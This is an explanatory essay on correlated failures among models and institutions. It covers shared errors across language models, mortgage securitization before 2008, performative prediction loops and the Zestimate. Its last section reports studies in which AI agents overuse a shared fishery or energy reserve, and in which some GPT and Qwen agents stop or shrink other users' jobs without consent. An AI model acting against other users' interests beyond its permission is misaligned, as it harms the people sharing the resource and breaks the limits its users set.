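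An average correlation can understate the chance that everyone fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted that they would all fail on 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. But Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine the chance of joint failure, which is what matters when institutions rely on several safeguards, as with the three inspections of a batch of medicine.

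Voting among models therefore often disappoints. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Some of that shortfall arises because the other fourteen models were weaker, which would lower the vote's score even if their errors were unrelated. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and no combination beat the best model.

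An organization that has several AI agents check one another's work may not notice when their errors line up. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when similar agents all make the same mistake, a human operator sees unanimous, confident agreement, just as if the agents were all correct.

### What diversity costs

It doesn't follow that institutions should always use different tools. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. If a hundred people compete for ninety jobs, ten will go without whether or not the employers share a ranking. When employers do share one, each hires the best candidates the others haven't taken. The argument assumes that employers fill every job by working down a list. It is weaker where a fixed pass mark decides who reaches a human recruiter, as at most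 of pymetrics's clients, because the number who pass can change. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several equally good algorithms together hold more information than one, but note that a single algorithm combining them could do at least as well, if anyone can build it in practice.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés, 60 applicants and 30 firms. When all the firms used one model, they were less likely to hire the best applicants than when they used a mixture of models. But the applicants who got jobs got employers they liked better, because those at the top of the shared ranking had several offers to choose from. Sending out many applications also helped less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances under a single model, but multiplied them by seven when firms ranked people at random. The firms did best when each used one of the newest models,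 even though those models shared more errors than a random mixture did. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that adding five weaker judges to the six strong ones doubled the number of effectively independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel scored 91.5 percent, below the 93.3 percent of the three strong judges voting alone.

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) derives a rule for when it is worth moving some users to a less accurate model to reduce shared error. The total loss is the sum of each user's own error and the shared error, which is counted again with a weight λ. Suppose the better of two models has an expected loss of 1 and the worse one 1.2, and the errors of users of the same model have a correlation of 0.5. If there are many users and the two models' errors are unrelated, moving a few users to the worse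 model lowers the total loss only if λ is above 0.2/(2 × 0.5 × 1), or 0.2. If the models' errors have a covariance of 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.2/(2 × (0.5 − 0.4)), or 1. At a covariance of 0.5 or more, no weight is large enough, and everyone should use the better model.

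## A chain of linked proxies: mortgage securitization before 2008

In American mortgage finance before 2008, institutions shared their errors and also passed them along a chain. Lenders made home loans, investment banks bought thousands of the loans, and investors bought securities that entitled them to the borrowers' payments. This process, called securitization, spread quickly among subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. According to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009), subprime lending rose from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006.

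Several parties stood between a homebuyer and the investor who would lose money if the buyer stopped paying the mortgage. Each tried to meet a proxy measure that the next party used as an input. Some built collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities made from slices of other securities.

| Party | What it worked to | What that stood for | Who relied on it next |
|---|---|---|---|
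| Broker | Number of loans arranged | Families matched to loans they could repay | Lender |
| Lender | Credit score and loan-to-value ratio | Chance of repayment | Investment bank |
| Investment bank | Average scores and geographic spread of a pool of loans | Safety of the pool | Rating agency |
| Rating agency | Losses a security could survive in a model | Chance that its owner is paid in full | Fund managers, regulators, CDO builders |
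| CDO builder | Ratings of the slices it bought | Safety of the new security | Rating agency again, then fund managers |
| Fund manager | Minimum rating in its mandate | Safety of clients' money | Clients |
| Bank regulator | Ratings of a bank's holdings | How much the bank could lose | Banks deciding what to buy |

### Who looked at the loans

Brokers earned commissions on the loans they arranged, whether or not the borrowers could repay. The same problem arose in the 1880s, when American companies sold bonds backed by farm mortgages. Local agents on commission approved loans too freely, which is partly why most of these companies failed in the depression of the 1890s. This earlier example comes from *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), which draws on 87 interviews.

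Lenders could give a distant buyer two numbers for each loan: the borrower's credit score, which sums up past repayments, and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the house's value. Fair, Isaac and Company had developed the usual score, FICO, for other kinds of consumer credit.

Investment banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on each pool in slices. Borrowers' payments went to the top slice first, and losses hit the bottom slice first. Credit-rating agencies graded each slice on a scale from AAA down to C, with BBB the lowest investment grade. To give a slice AAA, Standard & Poor's required it to survive defaults as bad as those of the Great Depression. The agency's model might put those defaults at 10 percent for a pool of good loans and 40 percent for a pool of risky ones, and the slices underneath had to be thick enough to absorb the losses. About four-fifths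 of a typical subprime security still earned AAA.

Buyers of AAA slices seldom looked beyond the rating. One of MacKenzie's interviewees called them "people who don't want to think", and many had little reason to. In a survey he cites, 74 percent of American fund managers had to keep to a minimum rating. Regulators also let banks hold much less capital (their own money, which absorbs losses) against highly rated securities.

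Buyers of the BBB slices, by contrast, would take losses early if borrowers defaulted, and some built their own models of mortgage default. They often asked for the records of individual loans, studied them for up to a week, and could insist that the investment bank change the pool. The bank usually had to listen, because many deals were not viable until someone bought those slices. By 2005 or 2006, CDOs were buying about 90 percent of them. CDO builders earned fees for completing deals and needed BBB slices in bulk, and the time for inspection had often shrunk to less than a day. As a result, the chain lost the buyers who had been checking the proxy against the loans themselves.

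### Hard and soft information

A credit score is hard information, which a lender can document and pass on. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by asking questions, such as that the borrower's job may end soon or that the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that securitization removed the reason to collect soft information.

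Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and the same loan-to-value ratio, and ten of them will default at a loss of $50,000 each. Interviewing all 100 would identify the ten and cost $500 per applicant. A lender that keeps its loans spends $50,000 on interviews and avoids $500,000 in losses. A lender that sells 95 percent of its loans, at a price that depends only on the score and the ratio, would avoid only $25,000 in losses for the same $50,000, so it stops interviewing. Investors anticipate this and pay less for every loan, as they do in Rajan and colleagues' model. The lower price does not get lenders to interview again, because investors cannot verify what a lender learned.

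The records of securitized subprime loans fit this account. Credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. Rates for people with the same score also became more similar, especially at low scores, where an interview would have been most useful. Meanwhile, the proxy improved every year, with the average score of subprime borrowers rising from 611 to 636.

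The economists then fitted a model of default to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans, and applied it to later years, when lenders sold about 70 percent. The model predicted that about 6 percent of the loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9 percent did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, and from 2003 they were larger for loans with little documentation. When the economists fitted and tested the model entirely within the early period, on loans with little documentation, the predictions were about right.

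House prices account for part of the gap, but only for loans made in 2005 and 2006. For 2006 loans, the model's average error was 25.5 percentage points. Refitting the model on every year up to 2005 cut the error to 15.1 points. Adding the later path of house prices in each state, which no forecaster could have known, cut it to 6.1. For 2005 loans, the figures were 14.7, 8.3 and 4.9. So 40 to 60 percent of the refitted model's error remained even with house prices included. For loans made from 2001 to 2004, adding house prices made little difference.

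Other things changed in those years. Cheaper funding could have led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, but interest rates should then have spread out, and they bunched together instead. Credit scores may have become more accurate, which would explain why they counted for more in setting interest rates but not the failure to predict defaults. In the published version of *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), Rajan and colleagues add that the interest rate itself became a worse predictor of default as securitization grew.

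### The dispute over a score of 620

A comparison across years can never exclude every other change, so *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, by Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, compares loans made in the same years. As a rule of thumb, investors were cautious about loans to borrowers with credit scores below 620. Borrowers who score 619 and 621 are nearly identical, so if loans just above 620 default more often, the lender's behaviour must differ. The paper uses a sample of more than a million loans from 2001 to 2006. Among those with little documentation, more than twice as many securitized loans were just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 also had a two-year default rate 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, against an average of 5 percent, although their borrowers had slightly better scores.

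Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, dispute the inference. Using data that include the loans lenders kept, they find that the number of loans and the default rate jump at 620 but the share of loans sold does not. They argue that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had required lenders to use credit-score cutoffs, and that widely used software then spread the 620 rule. On this account, lenders screened applicants below 620 more carefully whether or not they meant to sell the loan, so the borrowers they approved just below 620 were less likely to default than those just above it.

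Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one for loans bound for Fannie and Freddie and one for loans bound for private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18 percent of the loans of eligible size in their 2003–2007 sample had moved between the two kinds of owner. They also found the jumps in loans too large for Fannie and Freddie to buy, and in loans from 2008 and 2009, when the private market had collapsed. In Keys and colleagues' own figures for one lender, the share of loans sold rose by only 1.7 percentage points at the line while the default rate rose by 10. So small a change in incentive seems far too weak to explain that rise in defaults.

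Bubb and Kaufman's argument is stronger, and the jump at 620 is poor evidence that selling loans made lenders careless. Their argument mostly doesn't affect the work on default models, which does not use the cutoff. It also describes another way one score came to govern many lenders at once, through the same rule in the same software.

### From BBB to AAA in a second round

CDOs were built from slices rated below AAA. They rely on multiplying probabilities, as in the example of the three inspections of a medicine. Suppose two bonds each have a 10 percent chance of default, and two claims are sold on the pair, with the lower claim taking the first loss. The upper claim fails only if both bonds default, which happens 1 percent of the time if the defaults are unrelated and 10 percent of the time if they always coincide. The upper claim is therefore safer than a single bond only if the defaults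 don't always coincide.

Coval and colleagues simulated a fuller case with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond has a 5 percent chance of defaulting over five years and pays back half its value if it does. They set the correlation between defaults at 0.20 within each pool and zero across pools. The bottom slice of each pool absorbs the first 6 percent of losses, the middle slice absorbs losses from 6 to 12 percent, and the top slice absorbs the rest. The bottom slice almost always loses something. The middle slice loses money about 2 percent of the time and is rated BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The top slice, 88 percent of the pool, is rated AAA.

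They then put the 40 middle slices, all rated BBB−, into a new pool and cut it at the same points. The middle and top slices of the new pool both earn AAA, so 94 percent of it is rated AAA.

To see how much this depends on the estimate of 5 percent, they raised it. The table leaves out plus and minus signs.

| Bonds' chance of default | First round, middle slice | First round, top slice | Second round, middle slice | Second round, top slice |
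|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | BBB | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | B | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| 10% | CCC | A | below the scale | AAA |
| 12.5% | CC | BBB | below the scale | B |

If the default rate is 7.5 percent instead of 5 percent, the underlying bonds are still rated BB, but the AAA middle slice of the second round drops to the lowest investment grade. At 10 percent, that slice loses half its expected payoff and falls below the lowest rating on the scale. This happens because each first-round middle slice starts to lose money only when more than 12 of its 100 bonds default. In this model, that happens about 2 percent of the time at a 5 percent default rate, about 11 percent of the time at 7.5 percent, and about 27 percent of the time at 10 percent. A default rate half again as high as estimated therefore makes a first-round slice more than five times as likely to lose money. Of the 40 slices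 in the second pool, an average of less than one loses money at 5 percent, four or five at 7.5 percent, and eleven at 10 percent.

Errors in the correlation have a similar effect. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.40 lowers the second-round middle slice's rating from AAA to B. The example understates the risk because it assumes the 40 pools are unrelated.

### One model, two departments

The agencies used a Gaussian copula to estimate how defaults in a CDO would cluster. In this model, each asset has a hidden number drawn from a bell curve, and the asset defaults if its number falls below a cutoff that matches its estimated chance of default. A correlation setting controls how closely the hidden numbers move together. J. P. Morgan had given away a version of the model in the 1990s to encourage credit trading. Standard & Poor's adopted one in 2001, Fitch in 2003 and Moody's in 2004, so the whole market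 came to depend on a similar method and similar guesses about the correlation.

Standard & Poor's set the assumed correlation between two mortgage securities of the same type at 0.3, and Moody's settled close to that. According to MacKenzie's interviewees, the 0.3 came partly from the figure S&P already used for companies in the same industry, which had been chosen to match older practice. It looked cautious at the time because data for 1995 to 2002 suggested 0.06, but house prices had kept rising nationally in those years. One interviewee said that 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB slices unprofitable to build.

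The setting was too low because the agencies split the work between two groups, which together counted the same diversification twice. One group rated the mortgage securities. A separate CDO group took those ratings as inputs and treated each security much like a company's bond. Pooling many company bonds helps because each carries a lot of risk peculiar to that company. But a slice of several thousand mortgages from all over the country has already lost most of its peculiar risk, and what remains is mainly the risk that house prices fall everywhere.

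The agencies' rules made the pools alike, because they penalized regional concentration and issuers responded by spreading every pool across the country. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, point out that nearly all the loans in a pool also dated from the same period, which left the securities highly correlated by design.

Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency traced losses up from the mortgages out of curiosity and found a correlation of about 0.8. By the averaging formula, a hundred slices with a correlation of 0.3 diversify about as well as three independent ones, and at 0.8 about as well as one. These counts are rough, because the copula applies its correlation to the hidden numbers and not to the losses. The specialists were not responsible for rating mortgage CDOs at the time and knew their method was simple, so they never wrote it up. MacKenzie compares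 this with CDOs made from slices of other corporate CDOs, where a single group handled both stages and did trace losses to the underlying companies. Those deals were less profitable, and their market stayed far smaller than the one for mortgage CDOs.

Selection made matters worse at the same link. CDO builders wanted the highest yield they could get for a given rating, and bonds that yield more than others with the same rating are often overrated. This is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) compared the securities in 528 CDOs with equally rated securities outside them and found that downgrades were at least twice as severe for those in CDOs. Even after accounting for yield and other visible features, the securities in CDOs did at least 50 percent worse, so a careful buyer could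 not have spotted all of the problem.

The agencies did not always follow their models either. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one agency's data on 916 CDOs. The AAA share of a deal was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model allowed. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, about 43 percent, the agency added another 27 points. Deals with larger additions were downgraded more later. If the agency had followed its model and its published default standards, the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average. People often hope human judgement will correct a crude measure, but here it made the ratings less accurate. The data do not show why the agency made these additions, but an obvious possible motive is keeping issuers from taking their business to a rival.

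"Mild" does not describe the CDO builders' optimization well. They had free access to the rating agencies' software and could test designs before asking for a rating, so they could search directly for whatever scored highest. But MacKenzie found no sign that anyone foresaw the effect of the 0.3 when Standard & Poor's chose it, at a time when CDOs were far more varied. The builders' search did so much harm because it exploited an error that people further up the chain had made innocently.

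### What the losses were

The first-round AAA ratings mostly held. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) quotes the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who put losses on AAA subprime mortgage securities at 0.42 percent of principal by the end of 2013. They found losses of under $350 billion on all privately issued mortgage securities, or about 6.5 percent of their pre-crisis value, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*.

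Standard & Poor's CDO model gave a BBB mortgage slice a 0.49 percent chance of default within three years, but by July 2009, 56 percent of the BBB subprime slices issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. Cordell and colleagues explain that losses of about 8 percent on a typical subprime pool wiped out the BBB slices entirely, while the AAA slices were safe until losses reached 23 percent. In early 2007 most analysts expected losses of 3 to 5 percent. A CDO made of BBB slices could therefore become worthless, including its AAA part, when losses reached roughly twice the forecast.

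They count 727 CDOs built from mortgage and other asset-backed securities, worth $641 billion at issue. Of these, 472 deals worth $299 billion were made mainly of BBB slices, and the rest mainly of slices rated A or higher. They estimate eventual write-downs of $420 billion, or 65 percent, for the whole group. That is more than Ospina and Uhlig's total for all the mortgage securities, partly because CDOs could take on the risk of a bond without owning it. A CDO builder could sell a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a named bond fails, to someone betting against the bond. In this way CDOs took on $140 billion of exposure to $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds. One side's loss on a swap is the other side's gain, so not all of the $420 billion was a loss to society. The hedge fund manager John Paulson made $15 billion for his fund in 2007, mainly from such bets.

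### House prices, leverage and fraud

Falling house prices are the main rival explanation, and they were certainly necessary. When overdue subprime loans doubled in the downturn of 2000 to 2002, most owners of BBB slices escaped losses because borrowers in trouble could still sell their houses. Falling prices explain why so many families defaulted in 2007 and 2008. But it took the second round of pooling, and the assumption that pools from the same years would fail separately, for mortgage losses of 8 percent to wipe out a security rated as almost free of risk.

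Leverage, the use of borrowed money, explains why losses of this size nearly brought down the banking system. A bank with $3 of its own money behind every $100 of assets is insolvent after a 3 percent loss. An index based on AAA subprime slices fell by about 45 percent in the eight months after July 2007, far more than such slices eventually lost, although the index covered only some of the later securities. Owners without debts could have waited, but those who had borrowed against the slices faced demands for more collateral. Leverage was partly a product of the chain, because the capital rules let banks hold little of their own money against AAA-rated assets.

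The evidence that fraud contributed to the crisis has grown stronger with time. Griffin (2021) reviews the research in *Ten Years of Evidence* and concludes that misreporting and conflicts of interest were central to it. He puts the share of privately securitized loans with misreported information at 48 percent, according to a summary in DS News, a mortgage trade publication. The American Economic Association reproduces his comparison of California postal areas. From 2007 to 2010, house prices fell by an average of 44.6 percent in areas where more than 15 percent of loans were fraudulent, compared with 5.4 percent in areas where fewer than 3 percent were.

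The comparison cannot settle whether fraud or rising prices came first, since dishonest lenders may have gone where prices were already rising fastest. The World Economic Forum's *The role of mortgage fraud in the financial crisis* (2015) describes the work of the economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, who think the growing supply of credit drove the fraud, as lenders tried to make as many loans as possible. On that view, fraud is adversarial Goodhart at the first link and belongs to the chain's history. But if close to half the loans carried false information, people who knew their numbers were wrong caused a good part of the damage, and an account in which everyone optimizes mildly and in good faith leaves them out.

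### Making sellers keep part of the risk

If lenders grew careless because they sold their loans, the obvious remedy is to make them keep a share of the risk. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required many issuers of securitized loans to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk. Whether that is enough depends on how much it costs to screen applicants. In the example of the 100 applicants, a lender that keeps 5 percent of the losses still skips the $500 interviews, because they pay off only for a lender that keeps more than 10 percent. If an interview cost $200, keeping 5 percent would be enough.

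The remedy assumes that the seller knows better than the buyer, or would if it tried, but this was often untrue higher up the chain. The FCIC, the official US inquiry into the crisis, found that the largest losses fell on big arrangers of CDOs such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on the insurers that had guaranteed the securities. The arrangers had believed their own models and kept the slices that looked safest, which paid only about a quarter of a percentage point over the benchmark interest rate and were hard to sell. Citigroup alone wrote off $34 billion. Even a group of Morgan Stanley traders who had bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage slices lost the bank $9 billion on a trade in which they took on the risk of top CDO slices.

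So it matters which slice the seller keeps. The owner of a top slice is the last to lose money and has little reason to check loans, whereas the earlier buyers of BBB slices were among the first to lose money, and many of them did check. A rule would also have to follow the risk after the first sale. Cordell and colleagues found that the lower slices of CDOs, which would have given their owners a reason to check, went mostly into other CDOs.

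## Loops in which each optimizer changes what the others see

In the mortgage chain, errors mostly travelled one way, from lenders to the loans' eventual owners. An error can also come back to the institution that made it. A bank that overestimates how likely a customer is to default charges them more interest, and the extra interest makes default more likely. When the bank later compares its forecast with what happened, the forecast looks more accurate than it was.

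### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Traffic forecasts do this by sending drivers onto other roads, and stock forecasts do it when people trade on them. Organizations usually cope with changing data by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting the model to recent data and putting the new version to use. If the model itself causes the changes, each version changes the data used to fit the next.

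The simplest example in "Performative Prediction" is a biased coin, which can be translated into lending. Suppose a bank has two equal groups of customers. If it forecast that 50 percent of each group would pay late, 60 percent of the riskier group and 40 percent of the safer group would do so. The bank charges a group more when its forecast is higher, so every 10 points added to the forecast raises the share who pay late by 3 points. The bank first forecasts 60 percent for the riskier group, and 63 percent pay late. It retrains and forecasts 63 percent, and 63.9 percent pay late. The forecasts settle at about 64.3 percent, where they match the outcome and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

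A stable model does not necessarily have the smallest error. If the bank searched for the forecasts with the lowest average squared error, allowing for their effect on customers, it would forecast that 75 percent of the riskier group would pay late, and 67.5 percent would. That forecast is wrong by 7.5 points, but the average squared error would be about 2 percent lower than at the stable point, because outcomes are easier to predict the further they are from an even split. Forecast error is a proxy for how well the bank understands its customers, and a thorough search lowers it partly by making the customers more predictable. A bank that only retrains its model never finds these forecasts, because it treats its data as given.

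Retraining settles if the loop is weak enough. Perdomo and colleagues multiply how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit by a bound on how far the best-fitting model moves when the data shift by one unit. If the product is below 1, every round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. No stable point exists, and the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever, as might happen on a road that is clear only when the forecast shows a jam.

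### Eight institutions that never settle

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to several institutions that shift one another's data. For example, when several map applications forecast travel times on the same roads, the actual times depend on the routes that all of them recommend. Similarly, students write their university applications with several admissions policies in mind, so one university's policy can change the applications that others receive.

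To see how such links add up, suppose several banks each score how well a town's businesses are doing every year and lend accordingly. Each bank's new score is m, the score the data would support without any lending, plus 0.3 times its own last score and 0.1 times each other bank's last score. A bank's own last score raises its new one because its loans help its customers. The other banks' scores raise it because their borrowers spend money in the same town.

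Any of these banks alone would settle at the score s for which s = m + 0.3s, which is 1.43m. With seven banks, the equation is s = m + 0.9s, so all seven settle at 10m. With eight, it is s = m + s, which has no solution, and the scores rise by m every year. With nine, each year's rise is 1.1 times the previous one.

The multiplier in these equations is the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip around the loop. The links can also be negative, for example if every loan a rival makes takes a good customer away from a bank and leaves it with worse ones.

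| Banks | Loop gain with links of 0.1 | Scores settle at | Loop gain with links of −0.1 | Scores settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.43m | 0.3 | 1.43m |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.5m | 0 | m |
| 7 | 0.9 | 10m | −0.3 | 0.77m |
| 8 | 1.0 | never | −0.4 | 0.71m |
| 14 | 1.6 | never | −1.0 | never |

So the sign of the links determines whether the other banks amplify or damp a score. Too much damping can also keep scores from settling. With fourteen banks and links of −0.1, scores that start at zero jump to m, fall back to zero and repeat, because all the banks overreact to each other at once.

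When the links are positive, each added bank raises scores by more than the one before. The second bank raises every bank's score from 1.43m to 1.67m, while the seventh raises it from 5m to 10m, although both have the same small effect on each of the others. Mistakes also last longer. If one of seven banks scores the town one point too high for a single year, the next year's scores are 0.3 too high at that bank and 0.1 too high at each of the other six, a total of 0.9. The mistake eventually adds up to 10 points across all banks and years, compared with 1.43 for a bank on its own.

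At 10m, every bank's score fits its own data exactly, so a bank that checks only its forecasts finds nothing wrong. With eight banks, the growth would stop if one bank held its score at m regardless of its data, and the other seven would then settle at 11m. But that bank's data would support a score of 9m, so by its own measure of accuracy its forecasts would be the worst of the eight.

Real scores cannot rise forever as they can in the model, because banks run out of money to lend and businesses run out of uses for it. In practice, "never settles" means a boom that ends at some limit. The model also assumes that all the banks update at the same time and affect each other equally. If each were affected by only six others, a thousand banks would have the same loop gain of 0.9 as seven. The danger therefore depends on the total influence on each institution, and adding institutions increases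 it only if that total rises. The model also has no measure of whether an outcome is good. If the extra lending built useful businesses, a score of 10m might be a good result, and a score that settles could still be wrong. Narang and colleagues left open how well such stable points serve everyone together.

### Conditions for settling

For more general networks, Narang and colleagues prove that retraining settles if a combined measure of all the institutions' sensitivities is below 1. In the bank example, this measure is 0.92 for six banks and 1.02 for seven. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and retraining still settles with seven banks.

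*The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) gives a sharper test. It represents the institutions as a network that records who affects whom and how strongly, and computes the largest factor by which influence can grow as it circulates. Retraining settles if that factor is below 1. For the banks with positive links, the factor equals the loop gain, which is 0.9 with seven banks and exactly 1 with eight. The paper also constructs networks above the threshold in which every institution that learns only from its own local information has losses that grow in proportion to time, whatever retraining rule it uses.

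Negative links can instead make a system chaotic. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies many agents that predict the same outcome, where each prediction pushes the outcome the other way. Its motivating example is hedge funds that trade on their price forecasts. If the agents adjust slowly enough relative to their influence, they settle at a point that is also the best available. But in some settings the system becomes chaotic once there are enough agents, and tiny differences at the start lead to completely different paths. Adjusting more slowly only raises the number of agents needed for this to happen. The bank example with fourteen institutions showed a milder form of the same result.

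Averages over time may still be stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) considers players who each do about as well, over the long run, as the best single choice they could have made in hindsight. It proves that the mixture of all the models they used is stable, even if the players never stop changing models. Similarly, the fourteen banks' scores swing between zero and m and average m/2, which is their equilibrium. But a stable average does not help a business that needs a loan in a year when the score is zero.

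The same condition appears in AI training. Generative models, which produce text or images, may later train on their own output. The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction* reports a proof that this retraining settles if the models' output makes up a small enough share of the new training data.

### House prices and the Zestimate

Few researchers have measured a loop of this kind step by step. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) did so in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, which studies the Zestimate, the American property website Zillow's published estimate of a home's value. Sellers look at the Zestimate when they set a price, buyers look at it when they make offers, and Zillow uses the resulting prices to estimate the value of similar homes. The economists tracked homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, and used sudden updates to Zillow's algorithm to separate the effect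 of the estimate from that of the home itself. A 1 percent increase in the Zestimate raised the listing price by 0.733 percent. After listing, a 1 percent increase raised the sale price by 0.081 percent, with the listing price held fixed.

Because each effect is below one, a disturbance shrinks at every step. In a simulation with 10,000 similar homes, the economists raised all the Zestimates by an average of 20 percent, and prices were back to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. Errors in single homes mattered even less, because Zillow averages over comparable homes. In the real market, the Covid-19 emergency of March 2020 pushed prices up in some postal areas and down in others, and the gaps between those areas closed within a few months. This is good evidence for a loop gain below one in that market, though it covers only one shock and one algorithm.

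The feedback may strengthen over time. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, agree that an error in one home's price fades, but model a slower loop between the algorithm's stated confidence and people's trust in it. Zillow judges its accuracy by comparing its estimates with sale prices, which the estimates have already influenced. When sellers rely more on the estimate, it seems more accurate, so the algorithm displays more confidence and sellers rely on it even more. If nobody corrects this, sellers in the model end up relying on the estimate completely, and prices no longer depend at all on what buyers would otherwise want.

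Malik and Manzoor measured an average reliance of 15 percent, far from complete, so that a Zestimate $10,000 higher raises the sale price by about $1,500. Their data support the model's assumptions but don't confirm its end state. They do report, however, that when Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average width of the range it displays around an estimate rose from 22.7 to 24.7 percent, even though its estimates had become more accurate. The earlier ranges had probably been too narrow.

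The bank example fixes the links at 0.1, so reliance cannot drift. If the links among the seven banks strengthened to 0.12, the loop gain would rise from 0.9 to 1.02 and the banks' scores would never settle.

### AI agents that share a resource

Institutions can also change one another's circumstances by drawing on the same resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five AI agents shared a simulated lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, and then talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons were left, the fishery collapsed. The five agents could safely take 10 tons each from a full lake.

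Suppose five people fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and the stock left after each month's catch doubles. If each person takes 10 tons a month, the stock returns to 100. If each takes 11, 45 tons remain and grow back to 90. The same catch brings the stock to 70 tons the next month and 30 the month after, which is less than the 55 tons they would take in the fourth month. A fixed catch has a loop gain of 2 because each ton missing one month becomes two tons missing the next. The continued excess adds to this, so the shortfall more than doubles every month, and overfishing by 10 percent empties the lake.

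The agents knew these rules, unlike the agents in Manheim's threshold models, who cannot see the limit. But GPT-4o, the best of 15 language models, kept its resource alive for all 12 months in only 53.3 percent of runs, including similar tests with a pasture and a polluted river. Most of the models never kept theirs alive that long. Conversation cut overuse by 21 percent. Adding a newcomer who sought only its own profit lowered GPT-4o's survival rate to 33.3 percent. Piatti and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on the agents' inability to work out how their choices would affect the group in the long term. It helped to ask the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The models are long out of date, and stronger ones may do that reasoning unprompted.

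Newer work suggests that the problem persists in later models. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents share a renewable energy reserve. Each is told to keep its own electricity on, but none is told to protect the reserve. The paper describes the result as self-defeating overuse.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether the number of agents itself makes the difference. It compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Agents in some teams could message each other. The 77 scenarios covered a budget of AI computing shared by researchers, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a full clinic calendar and group bookings made by personal assistants. No scenario allowed every user to get everything they wanted. The table shows the results for two Claude models, with messaging allowed.

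| Shared resource | Measure of success | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

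With the group bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

The agents rarely failed by taking too much. In the computing task, many did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Some models did compete for the budget. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always received the request but had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

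Messaging was essential for the computing budget, where Opus 5 teams without it reached only 7 percent of the best result. In the clinic, messaging lowered the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 81.0 percent to 69.5 percent, probably because shared patient notes already held most of what the agents needed.

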